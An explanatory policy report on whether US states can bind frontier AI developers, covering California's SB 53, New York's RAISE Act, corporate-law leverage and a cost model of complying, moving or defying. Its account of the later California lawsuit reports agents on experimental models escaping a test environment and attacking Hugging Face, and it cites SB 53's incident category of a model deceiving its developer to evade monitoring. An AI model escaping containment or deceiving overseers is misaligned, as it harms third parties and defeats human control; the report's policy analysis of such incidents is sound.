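# Can a state regulate frontier AI development when algorithms are public and compute is mobile?

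## What does it mean for a state to have a hold on an AI developer?

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. In the United States, most of it so far comes from individual states. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois has since passed a law too. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. People disagree about whether any such law can bind a company that could do the same work elsewhere, because they disagree about what ties a company to a place.

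The laws identify developers by compute, the processing that chips do to train or run a model, measured in operations. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, together with its affiliates.

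A state has a hold on a company when it can enforce its laws against it, by collecting a fine, searching an office or closing a market. A law can cover a company that the state has no hold on. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 as reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition names no place, so read literally it covers a company in Seoul that has trained a frontier model but has never had a Californian customer. The trigger (the fact that brings a company under a law) is present, but California would have a hard time collecting a penalty.

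### What it takes to build a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI development, and adds the skilled people who combine them. Frontier development also requires electricity and money.

Algorithms are the model's architecture, the training procedure and the code for both. Many have been published, including the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which appeared in a 2017 paper. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors used roughly the amounts of data and compute already available at the time. Their advance came from a new idea, which is why people count as a separate input.

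Many companies can use the same method or dataset at once, but a chip can only be in one place at a time, and a frontier developer needs a great many chips. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large datacenters, estimates one Texas site's computing power as of November 2026 as equal to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), with 824 megawatts of power for the equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about two and a half times the Abilene estimate.

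Electricity can be harder to find. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' planned AI campus could, at full capacity, draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. As for money, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes funds in the region discussing taking part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

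### Training, internal use and deployment

A developer can make a model in one place and use it in another. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Researchers design the model and choose its data before the run, and afterwards they usually adjust the weights further, for instance using people's ratings of the model's answers.

Then staff can use the model inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this internal use differs from what customers see. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal model edit the company's code or launch new training runs. SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, but excludes giving an outsider access mainly for testing.

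Whether a model has been released or is used only inside the company matters a good deal for enforcement. Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. An internal model produces almost no such outside evidence, so regulators know roughly what the developer chooses to disclose, as Kwon and Casper argue. The most capable models may stay internal for a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies developing them, and that companies may cut back on outside releases to keep a competitive advantage.

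A rule triggered by a sale would apply to such a model late or never. SB 53 deals with internal use separately. By contrast, as Kwon and Casper read it, a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could not be enforced against a model until its developer released it.

### Two senses of "state"

"State" can mean a US state such as California or a country such as France, and the two have very different tools. A US state has courts, police and taxes, and it makes its own law on employment, contracts and charities. But it has no border controls, so California cannot stop a researcher from driving to Nevada with a laptop or require a license to export chips.

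A state is also bound by federal law. Congress can displace a state's rules with its own, which lawyers call preemption. Courts also read the Constitution as barring states from discriminating against trade between states or unduly burdening it, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes recent White House action to penalise states that make AI policy.

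A nation state controls its trade and can impose export controls, which are national rules on what goods and technologies may go abroad and to whom. The US government already does this for advanced AI chips. The EU can be grouped with nation states here because it runs trade policy for its members and sets conditions for entering their common market.

Sastry and colleagues think compute is an unusually good point for government to intervene, partly because chips are physical and a government can prevent people from getting them. The federal government can do that at a border but California can't, so a case for regulating AI through chips may be sound for the federal government and of little use to California.

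### One company, several places

OpenAI is a convenient example because so much of its legal structure is on the public record.

A state has a hold on an AI developer for as long as the developer's staff and offices remain on its territory, because its government can summon witnesses, inspect premises and protect employees who report wrongdoing. California has this hold on OpenAI, which has staff there and gave a San Francisco address in a January 2026 filing with the state (OpenAI, 2026). Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog, reports that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California.

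Most of the machines OpenAI uses are elsewhere. One site in its Stargate building programme is in Abilene, Texas. Texas has 15 of the large AI datacenters that Epoch AI covers, more than any other state; Ohio and Virginia come next with seven each. Texas could tax the Abilene site or refuse it power, but Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI only uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the hardware at the other US Stargate sites will belong to either Oracle or SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. A state that tried to put pressure on OpenAI through these machines would therefore be acting first against another company's property.

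A data center can't be moved once it is built, but planned capacity can easily go elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the extra capacity to other locations, and Microsoft then took an adjacent 900-megawatt site. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* relays reports of financing trouble and power delays, and regulation is not among the reported reasons.

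A Gulf government may soon have several kinds of hold on an AI developer at once, as host, customer and part-owner. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, is planned for Abu Dhabi. Lee reports that the emirate's government is a party to OpenAI's recent agreements there, and its sovereign funds are possible investors.

American companies incorporate under state law, which gives Delaware, a small state with few AI researchers, a hold on OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its present form, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, is a nonprofit foundation that controls a for-profit public benefit corporation. OpenAI could not make this change if Delaware's attorney general objected. Her review took about a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the concessions she obtained. On safety and security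 questions, the for-profit's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit keeps the power to halt a model's release.

These terms are stronger than anything in SB 53, and they did not come from an AI statute. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She would not have had this power over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

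California obtained its own terms through the law of charities, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that:

- the nonprofit and the for-profit will both have their headquarters in California;
- the nonprofit will give at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to move either one out of the state;
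- the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California;
- the Superior Court in San Francisco will settle disputes under the memorandum.

The memorandum is about as close as a US state has come to keeping a frontier developer in place, and its hold is still fairly weak. The promise about headquarters is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. Notice gives the attorney general time to investigate and perhaps sue, but the memorandum contains no express veto over a move. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions to the two attorneys general and treats the rule on directors' safety decisions, rather than the headquarters clause, as the most important.

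A state has a hold on a developer through property that a court can seize, and the charitable assets are one example. A fine is worth only as much as the state can collect, whether from a bank account, an office lease or the payments that local customers owe the developer.

The remaining hold is through sales. OpenAI has customers nearly everywhere, so nearly every government can, at least on paper, set conditions for selling to its residents, even if it has no datacenter or laboratory on its soil. The strength of this hold depends on how much the developer wants to keep that market.

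### The sceptical argument

Sceptics of state regulation start from how little of this a developer has to keep in any one place. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. **The methods are public.** Anyone can read the papers, and researchers who leave take their knowledge along. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede part of this: they class data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share and inherently difficult to control. The test is how much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is public, and how much stays inside companies.
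2. **A developer can get compute anywhere.** Staff in San Francisco already run models on machines in Texas, and large datacenters are also going up in Malaysia and the Gulf. This depends on who controls the chips and the datacenters, and on whether a developer can move a training run abroad or spread it over many sites.
3. **People can move.** No US state can keep them. Whether the researchers would go is another question.
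4. **So a developer can escape any one state's rules at low cost.** "Low" here has to mean lower than the cost of obeying, so this step depends on what the rules demand as well as on the price of moving. It needs an account of when a developer would comply, move or stop selling, and a look at whether companies have left places that regulated them.
5. **So the rules do not bind.** This follows only if the developer has moved whatever the law depends on, which makes it a question about what the state laws require and whom they reach.

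Even if no developer leaves, legislators who believe developers can leave may write rules so mild that they require only what companies would have done anyway. California's SB 53 offers some support for this reading. Brookings observes that much of it puts into law what the major companies already claimed to do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, records that the bill's drafters dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the analysis attributes those changes to "opposition concerns" in general, and ordinary lobbying would explain them just as well as fear of departures.

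### The opposing argument

A law need not depend on where training happens, so a state may still be able to regulate a developer that can move its training elsewhere.

1. **A developer wants to sell in large markets.** With single datacenters costing tens of billions of dollars, it can hardly do without the revenue. The test is again when a developer would rather stop selling than comply.
2. **A state can attach duties to the sale, or to the company itself.** SB 53's definition of a developer already ignores location. Whether California may apply it that widely depends on whether the courts, the president and Congress will let a US state regulate frontier AI.
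3. **Companies change what they do in order to keep a market.** They may even follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, because one standard is cheaper than several; lawyers call this the California effect or, for the EU, the Brussels effect. Brookings expects it of SB 53, on the ground that most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. The evidence to look at is whether earlier rules aimed at sellers abroad changed what those sellers did.
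4. **Moving a training run changes neither the customers nor the company.** A developer that trains in Abu Dhabi still has its Californian users, its Delaware charter and its San Francisco office.
5. **So the law follows the developer wherever it trains.** To get out from under it, a developer would have to give up the market, and its people and property in the state as well. What a state can regulate and what escapes it depends on how many developers could afford to do that.

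Both arguments could be right about the same company, which might move a training run to the Gulf and still file its reports in Sacramento. They conflict over a developer that trains abroad, keeps the model for internal use and has neither customers nor property in the state that wants to regulate it. Such a company makes no sale that would trigger the state's law, and a court there would find little to seize.

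## What do the state laws on frontier AI require, and whom do they reach?

Only one of SB 53's main duties depends on a developer releasing a model. The others begin when the company starts training one, discovers an incident or employs people to manage the risks. A law triggered by a sale would miss a developer that trains abroad and has no Californian customers, but most of SB 53's duties don't require a sale. On paper, then, a developer gains almost nothing by moving a training run to another state or country. The law's requirements and penalties are weaker than its reach.

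### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the bill would have required large developers to test their models rigorously for safety and reduce the risks they found. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* adds that they would have had to follow a safety and security protocol and report incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that they would also have needed a "kill switch" to shut a model off in an emergency.

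Critics feared the bill would stifle innovation and devastate open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed with its goals but objected that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of what the systems could do and how fast they were improving.

He then set up a working group to supply that evidence. One of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out its recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the resulting bargain, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. So far California has legislated more for the companies' part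 of this bargain than for the public checks.

### What SB 53 requires

The duties below come from the text of the act as AGORA reproduces it.

| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | Must the model be released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Starting to train a frontier model | No |
| Publish a report on the model, covering its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes |
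| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | Assessing that risk | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Discovering the incident | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making the statement | No |
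| Let risk staff report dangers and violations without retaliation | All frontier developers; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | Employing such staff | No |

The most important requirement in SB 53 is the framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it will respond, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles the risks of internal use. The law sets no standard for any of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

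A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, but it could write a weak framework that is easy to comply with. It may also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Lost share value doesn't count as damage.

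"Critical safety incident" is narrower than it sounds, too. Only these events qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

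Earlier drafts went further. Legislators later limited several of the categories to events that actually do harm.

The duty on internal use is unusual because it gives a state agency some information about models that the public may never see. But a developer only has to send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, so it can report little if it does few assessments. Its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, though the developer decides what to include. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose such assessments publicly.

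SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact. Legislators removed contractors from the new protection.

### Whom the duties reach

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. It covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and the act provides no way to lose that status. A San Francisco company that has already trained a frontier model and moves its next training run to Abu Dhabi would still be required to have a framework covering its frontier models, regardless of where it trained them.

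Deployment has no location either, so a release to Japanese customers alone would, read literally, call for a published report under Californian law.

Splitting up the company is of limited help to a developer trying to avoid regulation. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a developer couldn't get under it by training in one company and selling through another. But affiliates count only towards revenue. If a foreign subsidiary carried out an entire training run, the subsidiary would be the "person" who had trained the model, and its Californian parent could argue that it had not trained it. That argument would be harder to make if the parent's own staff had designed the run, and it wouldn't cover frontier models the parent had trained earlier.

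The law generally doesn't cover people who download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold, and ordinary fine-tuning takes far less.

Courts are unlikely to apply the act worldwide, even though its wording would allow that. California's courts normally presume that a state statute applies only inside the state unless the legislature clearly meant otherwise, and the dormant Commerce Clause may narrow the act's reach further. The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer with large federal contracts might benefit from the contract exception.

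New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 and effective in January 2027, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It therefore reaches a developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it to New Yorkers, and probably also one whose staff run an unreleased model from a Manhattan office.

The two approaches give different answers mainly for companies with little connection to New York:

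| Developer | California's SB 53, read literally | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad, sells in both states | Covered | Covered |
| Trains abroad, keeps the model internal, has staff using it in both states | Covered | Covered, because the model operates partly in New York |
| Has its offices in California, trains in Texas, keeps the model internal and out of New York | Covered | Not covered |
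| Trains abroad, has no staff, customers or property in the United States | Covered on paper, with little to enforce against | Not covered |

California's wider wording lets the state reach the third developer, which is a realistic case if companies keep their most capable models for internal use. It adds very little for the fourth. New York's narrower trigger also makes it easier for the state to rebut the accusation that it is regulating the rest of the world.

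Illinois's law, SB 315, is stricter in one respect because it requires developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. This duty would be hard to escape by moving a training run, since an auditor can examine a company wherever it trains. But Illinois still needs the company to cooperate. It is home to far fewer AI companies than California, so it would have to rely more on their wish to keep selling in Illinois.

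### Penalties

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Employees can bring their own cases over retaliation. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must still publish a report with each model and tell the state about critical incidents, but the act sets no fine if it fails to. This would matter if a well-funded laboratory trained a frontier model before it had much revenue.

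How much the low $1 million ceiling on fines matters depends on how courts count violations and what other consequences a breach has. A developer that has already written a safety framework for its own reasons spends little on publishing it, so a small fine plus bad publicity may be enough to make it do so. If California required something expensive, such as delaying a release while competitors took advantage of the delay, a developer could easily choose to pay the $1 million instead of complying.

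### The first year

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had, as a precaution, treated it as its first with "High" cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because, he said, the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, be honest about it and follow it.

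The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, and Fortune described an investigation only as a possibility. Whoever was right, the episode suggests that a law enforcing companies' voluntary promises gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

A much more serious case followed in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to the state's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more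 than 80 times during testing.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report any of this under SB 53, though a loss of control this serious ought to be an easy case for an incident-reporting law. The attack killed and injured nobody, as far as the state's account shows, so it would count as a realized catastrophic risk only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is the provision on deception. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue over whether they deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Jefferson Public Radio describes the law as setting a high bar for reportable incidents.

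Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. The complaint's title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provisions on public nuisance. In such a case the state might still cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice, but it doesn't need to prove one to win.

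The older laws also offer a better remedy. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. In this suit, the state is asking the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The fines it seeks are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000, though it might well count differently.

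OpenAI objects that it is being singled out. Its spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. But the complaint describes this engagement as blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The case is at an early stage, and the court has not yet tested these allegations.

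Even so, the suit helps show what hold a state has over a developer. Bonta is suing over conduct that took place before any release, and in his opening account of the case he gives no weight to where the machines were. The suit also makes it hard to argue that California is too afraid of companies leaving to act. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for half of the AI-related venture capital California attracted in 2026, money that helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

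Outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting system worked. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to produce anonymised summaries starting on 1 January 2027. The same start date applies to the Attorney General's summaries of whistleblower reports and to the Department of Technology's advice on whether to update the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the department can only recommend changes, which must then go through the legislature.

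### What California may add

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

Newsom's order of 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), told the Government Operations Agency to publish application criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. It also asked for advice by mid-November on whether the state could:

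- require large frontier developers to have verification organisations working inside their laboratories;
- require independent checks of the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- require a kill switch for frontier models, and have outsiders verify that it keeps working;
- widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the recent ones.

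The kill switch had been in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The last item would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

The recommendations, drawn up with a panel of four experts, came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving companies to choose their own, and independent testing would continue throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for critical incident reports, whistleblower protection for contractors and former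 employees, and a duty to disclose how much compute a developer uses to automate AI research.

Several of these measures would regulate what happens inside a laboratory long before a model is released, so a developer would gain less by keeping its best models internal. They would also increase the burden of complying, and so give developers more incentive to move beyond the state's reach. SB 53 has kept that incentive very low.

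To use its shutdown power, the state would still depend on having the developer nearby. A California official has no authority over a datacenter in Texas, so a shutdown order would have to go to the developer, whose managers could carry it out from San Francisco. A foreign developer with no one in the state could ignore it. If the dangerous model had open weights, its developer could not switch off the copies running on other people's machines.

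Auditors may depend on the companies they check. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to developers, and that the state should be able to revoke the licenses of auditors who lose their independence.

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. OpenAI had also opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI made the request within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when tighter rules were probably coming anyway, so the request is only weak evidence that OpenAI would accept costly rules.

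In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The first item in Newsom's order, issued days later, is similar. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when a competitor gets ahead, but a statute would prevent this.

The November recommendations are not yet law. Legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

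## When would a developer comply, move or stop selling?

Several of California's November proposals would cost developers much more than SB 53 does, giving them more reason to leave. A developer can obey the law, move out of the state, stop selling there, or break the law and face the consequences. If it cares only about profit, it will choose whichever option costs least.

The comparison needs a few quantities, all counted per year:

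- C is the cost of complying, beyond what the developer would have spent anyway.
- R is the cost of having moved. It includes the removal itself, spread over several years, and any staff or productivity lost.
- M is the profit from customers in the state, which the developer loses if it stops selling there.
- p × F is the expected fine for defiance: the chance p that the state proves a violation, times the fine F.
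- L is the expected cost of everything else that follows defiance, such as court orders and lost reputation.

Defying the law is cheaper than complying when C is greater than p × F + L. If the law applies to companies that work in the state, a developer can escape it by moving, at cost R. If it applies to companies that sell there, the developer has to stop selling there, at cost M. If either working or selling in the state is enough for the law to apply, the developer has to do both, at a cost of R + M.

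As written, SB 53 would still apply to a developer that left California and stopped selling there, but the developer would have little to fear from it, so R + M is a fair estimate.

R also depends on what the developer would have to move. If a California law applied only to chips located in the state, escaping it would cost OpenAI almost nothing, because most of the machines it uses are already elsewhere.

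Economists and political scientists have studied each of these options. Charles Tiebout's 1956 article *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* imagined residents who choose towns by their taxes and services and can move for free, so R is zero. The sceptical argument about AI assumes nearly the same. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) pointed out that unhappy customers or members can complain instead of leaving, and that people listen to them more when they could leave. A developer with a low R may therefore get the law softened just by threatening to leave. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995), which named the California effect after the state's rules on car emissions, is mostly about M.

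### A worked example

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a convenient example because it has had to publish its finances as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a San Francisco address for its principal offices.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its adjusted operating margin was 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). California produced 13.8% of US output in 2025, based on figures in *California’s economy leads again, grows another 5% in 2025* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The only published input for R is Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300 (Financial Express, 2026, *Anthropic revised S-1*).

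| Quantity | Yearly value | Published inputs | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | $1.4 billion | Revenue, margin, California's share of US output | California's share of Anthropic's sales equals its share of US output; every quarter is like the third |
| R | $1.1 billion | Headcount | All staff work in California; moving or replacing each costs $1 million, spread over five years |
| C, for SB 53 | $10 million | None | About six person-years of work at $1 million each, plus legal and reporting costs |
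| p × F | $0.5 million | SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation | One violation a year, with a 50% chance that the state proves it |

The staffing assumption comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo about a different law, which allowed five full-time staff for three months per model. The table is based on five models a year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns that such estimates are "notoriously unreliable". For a Californian rule on risk assessments, AEI got first-year estimates of 400 to 580 hours from two chatbots, while the official figure was 120. Even if C is five times too low, moving would still cost about twenty times as much as complying. C could also be too high, since Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices it already followed.

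The decision whether to defy the law is much closer. Ignoring SB 53 would save $10 million and carry an expected fine of $0.5 million, so it pays unless L is above $9.5 million. At a 15% margin, Anthropic would lose that much profit if it lost $63 million in sales, which is less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supply roughly a quarter of that revenue, so losing a single large customer over its defiance could cost Anthropic far more. On these numbers, the risk of losing business is a good reason to obey SB 53, and the fine adds very little to it.

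M is the least certain figure in the table. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on standard accounting, but losing its Californian customers would still cut its revenue by more than its costs, because it must pay for some of its computing contracts whether or not it uses the machines. M could therefore be several times $1.4 billion. But Anthropic was also so short of compute that it spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on expensive short-term capacity. With fewer customers, it could drop some of that capacity or use it to serve people elsewhere. Either would make M smaller.

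The 13.8% share could be too high, because Anthropic also sells outside the United States, or too low, because California's technology companies probably buy more AI than the average American business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger TheZvi, puts Anthropic's revenue over the past year at $35 billion. If that figure is a better guide than revenue from the latest quarter, M falls by about half.

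### Disclosure, audits and halting a training run

A law that required outside audits would cost more than one that required only disclosure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a fairly modest version, in which outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors also test a company's systems and practices against outside standards, with deep access to non-public information. That would take up senior researchers' time and create new ways for secrets to leak. It might cost $100 million a year, though that figure is a guess and probably too high.

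An order to halt a training run would cost a developer much more. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts them at $8.95 billion for the first half. That leaves about $3.3 billion a month for the third quarter. Suppose a large run uses a fifth of this and the chips sit idle during the halt, at a cost of $0.66 billion a month. If the developer also loses $0.34 billion a month in profit because competitors catch up, the halt costs $1 billion a month.

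The next table compares each law's cost with the three costs of escape. The last column shows how much in sales a developer would have to lose by defying the law before complying became cheaper, if SB 53's fine were the only one.

| Law | Assumed C | Does moving pay, at $1.1 billion? | Does ending sales pay, at $1.4 billion? | Does doing both pay, at $2.5 billion? | Lost sales that would deter defiance |
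|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $10 million | No | No | No | $63 million |
| Annual audit | $100 million | No | No | No | $663 million |
| One-month halt each year | $1 billion | No | No | No | $6.7 billion |
| Two-month halt each year | $2 billion | Yes | Yes | No | $13 billion |
| Three-month halt each year | $3 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | $20 billion |

Even if a developer could escape an audit law by moving, the law would have to cost about eleven times the assumed amount before moving became worthwhile. Regular halts, however, could lead a developer to leave.

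A single halt probably wouldn't make a developer move, because moving is assumed to cost $5.3 billion up front, more than a five-month halt would cost. Anthropic manages its computing capacity as one pool, so it could also reduce the loss from idle chips by switching the halted run's chips to serving customers.

The yearly figures mislead in the other direction if the halt applies only to developers that sell in California. If the law allowed it, a developer could stop selling there for just the length of the halt. It would lose about $0.12 billion a month instead of $1 billion, provided its customers came back. A state that wants the power to halt training would therefore be unwise to make that power depend on sales.

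A state could not enforce a halt with SB 53's fines. It would need a court order and managers within its reach whom a judge could jail for ignoring the order.

A smaller foreign developer might leave the market much sooner. With no staff in California, it has no R to pay and can avoid the law by giving up only M. If it had $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, and the same margin and share of sales in California, its M would be only about $10 million. That is roughly the assumed cost of SB 53, so the developer might reasonably decide to stop selling in California.

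### How a law can fail without anyone leaving

On these figures, moving out of California costs about 2,000 times the expected fine under SB 53. A developer that found compliance too expensive would therefore stay and break the law. The number of developers that leave is a poor measure of whether a law works, because all of a state's AI companies could stay without complying.

For fines alone to deter a developer, F would have to exceed C divided by p, which is $20 million for the disclosure law and $200 million for the audit law. Even the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53 would have been too low for either law.

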